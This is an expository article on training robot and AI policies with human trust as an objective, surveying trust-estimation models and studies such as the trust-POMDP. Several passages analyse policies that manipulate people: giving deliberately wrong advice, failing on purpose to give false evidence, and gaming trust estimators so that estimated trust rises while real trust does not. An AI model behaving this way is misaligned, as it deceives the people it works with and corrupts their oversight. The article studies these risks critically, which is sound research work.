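# Training Policies to Be Trusted: Human Trust as an Objective in Reinforcement Learning

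## What it means to train a policy for human trust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. At each step, the system observes a *state*, the facts about its surroundings that are relevant to its decision, and takes an *action*. The surroundings then change, and the system receives a *reward*, a number its designers chose to represent how well the task is going. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*. Training adjusts the policy to earn as much reward as possible.

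A simulated rescue mission by Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, shows the parts at work. A robot and a person search a series of sites. The robot enters each one first, scans for threats and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The advice is the action. The reward is negative, a weighted sum of the time the team loses and the harm the person suffers. A single mission can go well by luck, so training aims at the *expected return*, the average total reward over many missions:

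$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,n-1} x_n\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x_n$ is the reward at site $n$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward at the tenth site counts about 39% as much as the same reward at the first.

Sometimes the system can't observe part of the state, such as a person's opinion of the robot. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases. The system holds a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part. It updates this belief after every observation and uses it to choose its actions.

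To train a policy for human trust, designers represent a person's trust in the robot as a number somewhere in the problem the policy has to solve. In ordinary training, the person's opinion of the robot matters only if it happens to affect the reward.

### Trust and reliability

Guo and colleagues take their definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people come to rely on machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour, because other factors also affect whether a person relies on a machine. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it.

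*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) finds no agreed definition of trust in robotics and sets out a sociological objection to using the word for robots. Trust between people carries obligations on both sides and the possibility of betrayal. A robot can disappoint people but not betray them, so on this view roboticists are studying reliance on a tool. The objection may well be right about the word, but it changes little for engineers. A designer who wants to predict whether a driver will grab the wheel still needs to know what the driver expects of the car.

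Suppose a car's lane-keeping assist, which nudges the steering to hold the car between the lane markings, makes 1,000 corrections in a month and 980 of them are right. Its *actual reliability* is 98%. The driver notices all 20 bad corrections but only 80 of the good ones, because most good corrections are too gentle to feel. The system's *perceived reliability* is therefore 80%. The driver's *trust* is the attitude that grows out of this experience and out of what the dealer and neighbours have said. In this case, that trust is low enough that the driver turns the system off. *Calibrated trust* would match the 98%, and the driver would leave the system on.

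A driver can also trust the system too much. Someone who has used it only on well-marked motorways may never have seen it fail, and may then trust it on an unsealed road, where it does not work.

Perceived reliability affects trust strongly enough that some researchers use it as a proxy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), for example, measures trust indirectly through people's estimates of a system's accuracy, citing evidence that these estimates directly affect trust. Lee and See describe two ways trust can be misplaced. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of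 their benefit.

*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust in AI systems, measures calibration by subtracting an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. A gap above a chosen threshold is over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero is under-trust. Subtracting them requires putting an attitude and a measure of machine performance on the same scale, and a designer has to decide how. Matching trust to trustworthiness on average is also not enough, because people need to recognise the situations in which a system is unreliable and rely on it less in those, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses.

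*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) treats trust as a property of the human and trustworthiness as a property of the robot, and tells designers to maximise trustworthiness. A policy trained to maximise trust is instead rewarded for a property of the human. Better performance is one way to earn that reward, but there are others.

### Why designers want trust in the objective

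People switch off, override or ignore systems they distrust, and so lose their benefits. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) cites an international study in which lane-keeping assist cut crash rates by 19.1%, the largest reduction of any driver-assistance feature studied. Nearly 45% of drivers report having turned it off. In a January 2025 survey of 1,561 UK car owners by the consumer organisation Which?, 54% said they switched off at least one of five main assistance features at least some of the time (*Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*).

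Drivers who disable driver-assistance features often do so for reasons other than distrust. In a 2025 survey by the Australian insurer AAMI, reported by WhichCar, 69% gave annoyance, distraction or oversensitivity as a reason, and only 13% said they did not trust the technology. Ordinary design work can also solve some of the problem. *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports that lane systems were on in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles brought in for service, up from 51% in a similar study eight years earlier. The institute attributes the increase to carmakers having largely fixed the annoying alerts, which did not require a model of trust.

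Still, when distrust does lead people to refuse, the policy doesn't achieve the return that its designers computed for a cooperative person. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) goes as far as assuming that trust completely determines how closely a person monitors a robot and when they intervene. Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, simulate an aid organisation that distributes goods such as solar panels or cook stoves. Each simulated resident accepts a delivery with a probability equal to their current trust, which depends on the quality of past deliveries and how fairly their neighbours were treated. A policy that ignores trust will therefore plan deliveries that residents refuse.

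### Measuring trust after training, or including it

The simplest way to handle trust is to train the policy, let people use it, and then ask how much they trust it. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) did something similar, but they compared two hand-designed behaviors for a small robot that talked people through a puzzle. One version offered help and encouragement when the person seemed stuck or frustrated, while the other mostly answered when asked. On a 21-item questionnaire afterwards, people reported more trust in the first version, although task accuracy did not reliably differ. The study was a small pilot and participants were not assigned to groups fully at random, so the result is only suggestive.

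A designer who has such scores can accept one of the robots or reject both, but the questionnaire comes too late to produce a different one. Including trust in training changes which policy the search finds. As a toy example, suppose training could end in any of three policies, with trust rated on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Expected return | Trust | Return + 20 × trust | Return + 200 × trust |
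|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.4 | 108 | 180 |
| B | 96 | 0.7 | **110** | 236 |
| C | 70 | 0.9 | 88 | **250** |

Training on return alone selects A. If the company then surveys its users and requires trust of at least 0.6, A fails and the company has no policy to release. B would have passed with four points less return, but the training did not reward trust. Training on return plus 20 times trust selects B. Raising the multiplier to 200 selects C, which gives up a further 26 points of return for the last 0.2 of trust.

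The best policy changes from A to B at a weight of about 13 (4 divided by 0.3) and from B to C at 130 (26 divided by 0.2), so each policy is best for some range of weights. The weight is the number of points of return that one unit of trust is worth, and it can't be derived from the mathematics. The table also doesn't show why people trust C. They may trust it because it is careful or because it hides its failures.

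Something like this trade-off shows up with real people. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a controller for a self-driving car that has to merge in front of a human driver. It plans its moves afresh as it drives and involves no reinforcement learning, but its objective contains a single weight that shifts it between trust, which it pursues by being predictable, and influence, which it pursues by keeping the driver guessing. Thirty people drove 20 simulated merges against each of three versions:

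- With all the weight on trust, the median trust rating was 5 out of 7, but drivers learned that the car would give way and increasingly took advantage of it.
- With all the weight on influence, drivers yielded more and the rating fell to 2.
- A version that switched between the two settings held drivers back about as well as pure influence did, with a rating of 3.

Balepur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the comparison, though only on simulated communities. They trained one policy without trust information, one with the residents' initial trust levels and one that estimated those levels from other signals. Access to the trust levels changed outcomes greatly when the organisation cared equally about saving resources and serving people. The policy that used estimates did the most for fairness and trust, but it made the organisation itself less successful.

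Human feedback can also guide behaviour while it is still being tuned. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), a person repeatedly chooses between two settings, and an algorithm uses each choice to adjust the robot's motion, including its distance from the person and how high it reaches.

### Where trust can enter

Trust can enter the problem as a hidden variable, as a term in the reward or as a constraint.

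When trust is a *hidden variable*, it is part of the state of a POMDP, and the policy acts on its belief about that trust. The reward can stay the same. Suppose the returns in the table assume a person who never interferes, but a real person leaves the system running with a probability equal to their trust, and the system earns nothing the rest of the time. The expected returns become 40 for A, 67.2 for B and 63 for C, so B now has the highest return even though the reward doesn't include trust.

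The weakness of this approach is that trust counts only as far as it raises task reward. Guo and colleagues assume a partner who tends to do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. The policy with the highest task reward then reverses its advice once trust drops below a threshold, recommending the wrong action so that the person takes the right one. *ToP-ToM* (2023) found similar reverse psychology in a simulated cheat game when training did not account for trust.

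A *term in the reward* gives trust a value of its own, as in the last two columns of the table. Guo and colleagues add one to discourage that manipulation. The term can also be based on behaviour that plausibly reflects trust. *Res-HIL* (2026), on training robot hands with human help, does not mention trust in its reward, but it penalises the steps just before a person intervenes. The penalty is largest at the last step, shrinks by a constant factor for each step further back, and is small enough overall not to outweigh the task reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements, goes further and makes human approval the main thing it rewards.

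With a *constraint*, the designer sets a minimum level of trust but not how much task return to give up for it. Requiring trust of at least 0.6 selects B, and requiring 0.8 selects C. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, which is to maximise the return $J(\pi)$ while keeping a cumulative cost $J_C(\pi)$ at or below a limit $d$. A common way to solve this is to subtract $\lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$ from the return and raise the weight $\lambda$ whenever the policy breaks the limit. In practice, the constraint becomes a reward term whose weight the algorithm finds. The constraint can also apply to task return. Guo and colleagues raise trust while capping the loss of task return, and a cap of five points would select B.

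*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested explicit trust requirements with 21 people in a driving simulator, again using a planner instead of a trained policy. The car had to visit three intersections in order, keep trust at 2 or above on a 7-point scale, and arrive with at least a 50% chance that trust was 6 or higher. Routes planned with trust in mind met all these requirements 85% of the time, against 77.5% for the shortest routes, and average trust was 4.60 against 4.39, which are small differences for a sample of 21 people.

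Whichever place designers choose, they need a numerical measure of trust, which they cannot observe directly. Yu and colleagues had drivers report their trust with buttons on the steering wheel, and took their model of how trust rises and falls from an earlier online study of 100 people.

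## Turning human trust into a number

Asking people is the most direct way to get a *trust estimate*, a number that stands for their trust. An early questionnaire comes from Muir, who studied operators of automatic process controllers. In one version, people rate from 1 to 10 how well they can predict the system's behavior from moment to moment, how much they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with future situations, and how much they trust it overall.

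Some questionnaires come close to measuring perceived reliability instead of trust. Heron and Lau used two questionnaires. One includes questions such as what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and the other asks how people felt, such as whether the robot's movements made them uneasy. A fast, accurate robot arm that swings close to someone's face could score well on the first and badly on the second. People answered both after the task, so their answers may miss changes in trust during it.

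Researchers can ask people about their trust more often, but this interrupts them. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) gave people the same 14-item questionnaire at five points in an experiment. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, prompted people supervising a simulated drone to press a button every 5 to 10 seconds to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Several recalled pressing the wrong button by accident.

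### Behaviour, the body and the robot's record

Behaviour is easier to collect. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), for example, a person with low initial trust stepped in when a table-clearing robot reached for the wine glass first. In Xu's study, 21 roboticists watched the drone follow roads and coastlines and could take over the steering at any time. How often they took over was closely related to the trust they reported after each one-minute session, much more closely than the drone's own count of its failures.

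Trust can still change without affecting how often people override the robot. When the roboticists repeated the same routes, they took over at about the same rate but reported different levels of trust. Not every override reflects distrust, either. Some interventions in Xu's study happened because the drone had to switch to a new target, and some people like to be in control.

Physiological signals can be measured without the person saying or doing anything. *PPTP* (2025) combined such signals with a measure of how well a person and a robot were building block structures together. It classified trust into three levels with 81.1% accuracy and into seven with 74.3%. Those figures don't show how accurate the physiological signals would be alone, because the performance measure contributes to them. A racing pulse may come from fear of the robot or from the effort of the task, and the sensors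 can be intrusive and noisy.

Trust is easiest to estimate from the robot's record of successes and failures, which requires no sensors or questions once someone has fitted a model to it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports a 2021 meta-analysis of 142 studies in which robot performance had a correlation of 0.60 with trust, the highest of any factor. Squaring that correlation shows that performance accounts for roughly 36% of the variation in trust. The rest depends on factors such as the robot's appearance, the person's general readiness to trust and the task. An apology or a denial after a failure may also change trust without changing the record.

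### The Beta model

The best-known model that uses only the record comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It treats trust before the $n$th task as a random number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution:

$$t_n \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_n, \beta_n), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t_n] = \frac{\alpha_n}{\alpha_n + \beta_n}$$

Here $\alpha_n$ is the person's accumulated good experience with the robot and $\beta_n$ their accumulated bad experience. The expected value serves as the trust estimate. After each task, the two totals change as follows, in the form that Guo and colleagues used for their rescue mission:

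$$(\alpha_{n+1}, \beta_{n+1}) = \big(\alpha_n + w_s\,p_n,\;\; \beta_n + w_f\,(1 - p_n)\big)$$

The robot's performance $p_n$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and values in between can represent partial success. A success therefore adds $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds $w_f$ to $\beta$. Suppose $w_s = 10$, $w_f = 20$, and the person starts with $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 50$.

| | α | β | Expected trust | Change |
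|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 100 | 50 | 0.667 | |
| After a success | 110 | 50 | 0.688 | +0.021 |
| After a failure | 100 | 70 | 0.588 | −0.078 |

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three patterns found in earlier experiments. One is *continuity*: trust at any moment depends heavily on trust the moment before. Each update adds to the existing totals, so one task rarely changes trust much.

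Another is *negativity bias*. The failure in the table lowers trust nearly four times as much as the success raises it. The larger weight on failures explains only part of this. If both weights were 10, a failure would still lower trust to 0.625, a drop twice the size of the gain from a success, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. The effect can reverse. For a sceptic at (50, 100), a success raises trust from 0.333 to 0.375 and a failure lowers it to 0.294, so the success changes trust slightly more even though its weight is half as large.

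The third regularity is *stabilisation*. Someone at (1000, 500) has the same expected trust as in the table but ten times the experience, and a failure lowers their trust only to 0.658. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability $r$, its actual reliability, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

With the weights above, trust settles at 0.667 for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time and at 0.818 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. It settles at $r$ only if the two weights are equal, or if the robot always succeeds or always fails. In this model, then, a person who gives failures more weight than successes never reaches calibrated trust in an imperfect robot, however long they work together. A designer who subtracts reliability from this estimate will keep finding under-trust.

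The starting totals and the two weights differ from person to person. To fit them, Guo and Yang combine a new person's trust reports with the values they found for earlier people. They tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' threat alerts, which were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang fitted the model to 38 people, gave it the remaining person's reports from the first 10 trials and every tenth trial after that, and predicted that person's other reports.

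The typical error (root mean square error) was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.059 when people reported their trust every second trial and rose to 0.085 when they reported it every 25th. Most people's trust followed the predicted pattern, but for some it swung up and down throughout, and four people almost always reported very low trust regardless of what the drones did. For those four, the drones' record of successes and failures is nearly useless as evidence of trust. The test also lasted only about an hour, the drones' reliability didn't change, and people learned about mistakes at once.

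### Models that use more evidence

OPTIMo, which Xu developed with Gregory Dudek in 2015, adds the person's own reactions. It divides time into short windows, three seconds long in the main example, and keeps a probability for each possible level of trust. In each window, the robot's recent performance $p_k$ first shifts these probabilities. The expected trust becomes

$$\mu_k = t_{k-1} + \omega_b + \omega_p\,p_k + \omega_d\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$$

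where the three weights $\omega$ belong to that particular person and capture a constant drift, the effect of current performance and the effect of a change in performance. The model then lowers the probability of trust levels that fit badly with what the person just did. An override, for example, makes low trust or a recent fall in trust more likely. It counts for less if the person is known to take over often, or if there was an outside reason such as a new target. The model also allows for button presses made by mistake.

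Xu trained a separate model for each of the 21 roboticists on their first five sessions and tested it on the last five. For one participant whose results the thesis gives in detail, the error was 0.09 and the correlation between predicted and reported trust was 0.91. Those figures are based on only five trust reports. In 72% of windows, the model also correctly predicted whether this participant was overriding the drone.

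Guo and Yang report a much larger error for OPTIMo (0.139) than for the Beta model (0.072). However, they gave OPTIMo only the performance history so that all the models would work from the same information. Their comparison therefore leaves out the overrides and button presses that OPTIMo was built to use.

A different extension keeps the Beta distribution but updates it during a task. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, had a robot arm carry a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps. The robot first learned from a person's demonstrations a function that scores how good each step is, from −1 to 1. A step whose score $r$ is above a threshold adds $w_s r$ to $\alpha$, and any other step adds $w_f e^{|r|}$ to $\beta$. Older experience gradually loses weight. Since $r$ is at most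 1 and $e^{|r|}$ is at least 1, bad steps count for more even when the two weights are equal.

The experiment had one participant, a 25-year-old man with a technical background in the field. The researchers compared their model with the original Beta model on five test runs, using his trust rating at the end of each:

- In the first two runs, the original model came closer, with errors of 5.6 and 0.1 percentage points against 9.3 and 0.9.
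- In the last three, the original model was 18 to 19 points off, and the fine-grained model between 0.2 and 9 points.

These errors depend partly on how the researchers turned a seven-point rating into a percentage. They set "neutral" at 50% and the steps above it at 70%, 90% and 100%, so one step is sometimes worth 20 points and sometimes 10. A more serious problem is that the participant gave no ratings during a run. In the first run, estimated trust fell from 16% to below 10% and then climbed to 21%, but no one can check whether his actual trust did the same, so the new part of the model remains untested.

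### The three-layered framework

Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad (2026), in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, start from a person's general tendency to trust others and their trust in the robot once they know the task. They measure both by questionnaire and use the average as the starting value $T(0)$. The third layer is trust learned from experience. Each update moves trust a quarter of the way towards an experience score $E$:

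$$T(t+1) = T(t) + 0.25\,\big(E(t) - T(t)\big)$$

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |P_i C_i - C_i R_i| - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |K_i - F_i|$$

The researchers tried this in a card game in which a small humanoid robot, NAO, advised people whether their opponent was bluffing. For each of $N$ decisions, $C_i$ is 1 if the person rejected the advice, and $R_i$ is 1 if the risk of losing was high. $P_i$ is 1 if the advice was right or if the person rejected wrong advice. $K_i$ is 1 if the person expected the robot to fail, which the researchers infer from a rejection, and $F_i$ is 1 if it did fail. Putting these definitions into the formula gives the amount that each decision subtracts before averaging:

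| Decision | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 0 | 0 |
| Follows wrong advice | 1 | 1 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects right advice | 2 | 1 |

Some of this is sensible, since following wrong advice should count as a bad experience. But rejecting wrong advice when the risk is high carries no penalty, so it counts as being as good an experience as receiving right advice. And a person who always rejects right advice at low risk has an experience score of −1, although the researchers intend the score to stay between 0 and 1.

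Forty-five people played four sessions of the game. Questionnaire scores and the session number together explained 75% of the variance in the model's score, but the model's score explained only 6.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. The second figure is the one that matters to a designer who has the model's score and wants to know the trust. It is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.847 that Alzahrani and colleagues also report between the two measures, which implies that each should explain about 72% of the variance in the other. Part of any agreement is also built in, because the model's starting value uses the same questionnaire that later serves as the test.

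An earlier study with the same formulas supports the lower figure. In *The Architecture of Trust*, Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025) had 25 people play a memory game with advice from the same type of robot, which was right about 80% of the time. The correlation was 0.231, or about 5% of the variance. Over four sessions, the model's score rose from 0.678 to 0.744, while trust on the questionnaire barely changed, going from 0.678 to 0.672. The researchers suggest that questionnaires may be too insensitive to detect growth in trust, but it is at least as likely that trust didn't grow and the model was wrong.

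### When the estimate becomes a reward

A designer who only wants to monitor trust can accept a modest average error. Once the estimate is part of the reward, the average error is a poor guide, because the policy influences which experiences people have with the robot, and training favours the ones that produce high estimates. Suppose an estimator is exactly right about nine policies, none of which people trust above 0.8, but gives a tenth policy 0.85 when people's real trust in it is 0.6. The average error is only 0.025, yet training on the estimate alone selects the tenth policy, where the error is 0.25.

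The Beta model has this kind of weakness because it counts all successes equally. Ten successes take the person in the earlier example from (100, 50) to (200, 50), and expected trust rises from 0.667 to 0.8. A rescue robot that could choose its own sites might achieve the same increase by searching ten small, empty rooms. Guo and Yang's data can't show whether people would trust the robot more for doing this, because their drones never chose which tasks to do.

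The three-layered framework can give a high trust score to a robot that gives bad advice. Alzahrani and colleagues plan to use this score in reinforcement learning, where it could help to shape the reward. If a robot gives wrong advice only when the risk is high, and the person catches every mistake, the table above subtracts nothing for those decisions. The experience score is then a perfect 1, and estimated trust rises towards 1. The experiments couldn't have revealed this because the robot followed a script and had no reward to maximize. Alzahrani and Ahmad warn that people could use such models to inflate trust beyond what a robot deserves, but a training algorithm could also do this without anyone intending it.

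Estimates based on compliance have another problem, because people may follow advice more often without trusting it more. In their simulation, Guo and colleagues set the chance that the person follows the robot's advice equal to the person's trust. This is convenient for simulation, but it is risky to use the compliance rate as a measure of trust. Someone whose trust is 0.6 might follow 60% of the advice when they have time to think, but all of it when they are busy. If they are busy half the time, they follow 80% overall. A policy rewarded for compliance can push that rate towards 100% by giving more of its advice when the person is busy, even though their trust stays at 0.6.

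OPTIMo can account for outside causes of an override, but only those its designers thought to record. If a self-driving car learned to turn so late that the driver had no time to grab the wheel, the lack of overrides would look like trust.

The remedy is to test the estimator again on the trained policy, with new people and trust reports that were not used in the reward. Guo and Yang's results suggest that even occasional reports help, since their estimator's error fell steadily as people reported more often. If estimated trust has risen during training but trust in the new reports has not, the policy has learned to exploit the estimator.

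## Planning with trust as a hidden variable

One way to keep a policy from exploiting a trust estimate is to leave the estimate out of the reward and use it only to predict what a person will do. The best-known example is the trust-POMDP from *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018).

### The trust-POMDP

A robot arm and a person clear five objects from a table: three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object themselves. The reward depends only on how the clearing goes. The last two columns of the table give the probability that the person lets the robot carry on if they think it has a 50% or a 90% chance of succeeding. These probabilities come from a formula explained below.

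| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Carries on, at 50% | Carries on, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62% | 71% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 27% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 5% | 86% |

The person's choice could depend on everything the robot has done so far. To keep the problem manageable, Chen and colleagues assume that one number, the person's trust $\theta$, sums up that history. The state is a pair $(x, \theta)$. The robot can see $x$, the list of objects still on the table, but not $\theta$, which runs from 1 to 7.

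A trust dynamics model describes how $\theta$ changes after each outcome $e$, such as "the robot moved a bottle" or "the person took the glass":

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e \theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

Trust after an outcome is a linear function of trust before it, plus random variation, and each type of outcome has its own line. Suppose the line for failure has slope $\alpha = 0.6$ and intercept $\beta = 0.8$. Trust of 4 then falls to 3.2 on average and trust of 6 falls to 4.4, so the more trusting person loses twice as much. The fitted lines also showed larger losses at higher trust. Unlike in the Beta model, past experience has no effect beyond current trust, so a tenth success changes trust as much on average as a first one at the same level of trust.

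A trust-behaviour model then turns trust into a choice. The person's confidence $b$ that the robot will manage object $j$ rises with trust, and the chance $P$ of letting it carry on rises with the reward they expect if they do:

$$b = S(\gamma_j \theta + \eta_j), \qquad P = S\big(b\,r_j^{S} + (1-b)\,r_j^{F}\big), \qquad S(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_j^{S}$ and $r_j^{F}$ are the rewards for success and failure, and $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$ are fitted to data. For the glass at 50% confidence, the expected reward is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −3, and $S(-3)$ is about 5%. Trust therefore matters a great deal for the glass and hardly at all for the bottles. Oddly, under this formula, someone certain of success would still take a bottle away from the robot 27% of the time, because only one point is at stake.

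The robot's belief is a probability distribution over the seven trust levels. The robot picks the object with the highest expected total reward, including how the outcome will affect trust and later interventions. How much it learns from the person's response depends on the object. If the robot gives equal probability to 50% and 90% confidence and the person lets it take the glass, the probability it gives to 90% confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.95. It would rise to 0.75 for the can and only 0.53 for a bottle.

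A standard planning program computes the whole policy from these models in advance, so the robot doesn't learn by trial and error. The program maximises the same expected return as in reinforcement learning, with a discount factor of 0.99.

Chen and colleagues tested whether trust belongs in the behaviour model by comparing the model with a version in which the person's trust never changes. The model with changing trust fitted slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40, but it has at least three more parameters. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, deducts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, which cancels the gain. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that trust drives interventions, and the experiments with the finished policy are better evidence.

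### Bottles first, glass last

The researchers fitted the first model to data from 76 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and answered Muir's trust questionnaire after each object. The longer journal version, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, adds a second round of data in which the robot often failed, for 222 usable participants out of 231. Both papers report the same policy tests, so the tested policy used the model fitted to the first 76 participants.

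Those tests compared the trust-POMDP policy with a "myopic" policy, which ignores trust and moves the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP policy moved the three bottles first, then the can, then the glass. The robot always succeeded, so every intervention lost the team points, but participants didn't know in advance that it would succeed.

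Online, 101 people worked with the trust-POMDP policy and 100 with the myopic one. When the robot started with the bottles, people stepped in 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass. Team reward was significantly higher with the trust-POMDP policy (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006), although policy explains only about 4% of the variation in reward between people.

The difference was larger with a real robot and ten people per policy (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004). Nobody in the trust-POMDP group intervened at the can, and there were 71% fewer interventions at the glass than in the other group, which is consistent with two people intervening instead of seven.

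Average trust did not differ significantly between the two policies in either experiment, even though people stepped in less under the trust-POMDP policy. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by a primacy effect: the same success raised trust more when it came early. With the myopic policy, many people took the glass away at the start, but those who let the robot move it gained a lot of trust at once, and the two effects roughly cancelled in the average. The trust-POMDP policy received more reward because trust had already grown by the time the robot reached for the glass. It worked with people despite an error in its linear trust model, which cannot represent an effect of timing as such.

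A policy that simply maximises trust behaves much like the trust-POMDP policy on this task, and the human samples were too small to tell the two apart. In 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-POMDP policy earned significantly more reward (F(1,9998) = 26.03, p < 0.001).

### Failing on purpose

The two policies differ when the robot often fails at a task. The journal version simulates a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Each attempt then scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person takes the glass. The policy with the highest return now starts with the glass, because people are most likely to step in before they have seen the robot succeed.

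Chen and colleagues then let the robot fail deliberately at any object and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. With these changes, the best policy reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot can go for the glass without further preparation. If the person lets it carry on, trust is probably high, so the robot drops the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass. By then the person is likely to take over.

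The cut in the bottle reward matters a lot. Dropping all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if the person becomes at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the original reward, the robot would give up as much as 3 points and would need an increase of about 38 percentage points. Deliberate failure therefore depends on the particular rewards, and a designer who sees it in one setting shouldn't expect it everywhere.

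A policy that maximises trust in the same simulation starts with the glass. Trust is lowest at the start, so the person is likely to step in and never see the robot fail. If they don't step in, an early failure does less damage because there is less trust to lose. Over 10,000 runs each, the return-maximising policy averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising policy −1.65 (F(1,19998) = 18.04, p < 0.001). The gap is small, but pursuing trust for its own sake can reduce return.

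Chen and colleagues describe the robot's deliberate failures as calibrating trust. The failures do bring the person's decision about the glass into line with the robot's actual reliability, but they do so by giving false evidence about its ability to handle bottles. This works in the simulation because the model uses a single trust value for every object. A real person might conclude that the robot is bad at bottles and still let it take the glass. Models can represent a person's state with more than one variable. Mun and colleagues' merging car, for example, tracks a driver's slowly changing belief about the car separately from the driver's current strategy.

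Nobody in these experiments met a robot that failed on purpose, but *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people might react to one. In this preregistered online study, people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet money either on its next attempt or on a coin toss. Different kinds of failure affected perceived reliability differently. When a success immediately followed a failure in the same video, people judged the robot as if the failure had not happened, and later successes also repaired the damage. A robot that drops bottles to seem less reliable would therefore have to reach for the glass before succeeding at anything else, as the simulated policy does.

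A robot can also show its limits without breaking anything. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) had people and a robot collect items on a shopping list that only the person knew. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, and could show this by hovering over them. Its planner separately estimated what the person believed about each of the robot's abilities, and received extra reward when those beliefs were accurate. The researchers recruited 28 people and analysed data from 24. Teams with this robot earned more than teams with a comparison robot in the last three of five rounds (t(22) = 3.47, p = 0.002), and people reported more trust in it at the end (p = 0.037). The comparison robot had neither the ability estimates nor the extra reward, so the study can't separate their effects.

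### When to ask for help

A robot can also ask for help before the person has to step in. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves while a person supervises with a joystick. For each object, the robot either tries to collect it alone or asks the person to do it. The team earns 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks and 0 if the person interrupts, and loses 4 if the robot fails. When the person doesn't interrupt, the robot succeeds 97% of the time on easy objects and 75% of the time on hard ones, where obstacles block the way.

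Trust in this model is either high or low. The researchers estimated its effects from 33 participants with usable data, each of whom supervised 71 attempts. People almost always let the robot try easy objects, but they let it try hard ones 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. Success on a hard object restored low trust with probability 0.64, while success on an easy one didn't restore it. When the robot asked for help with a hard object, this restored low trust with probability 0.13.

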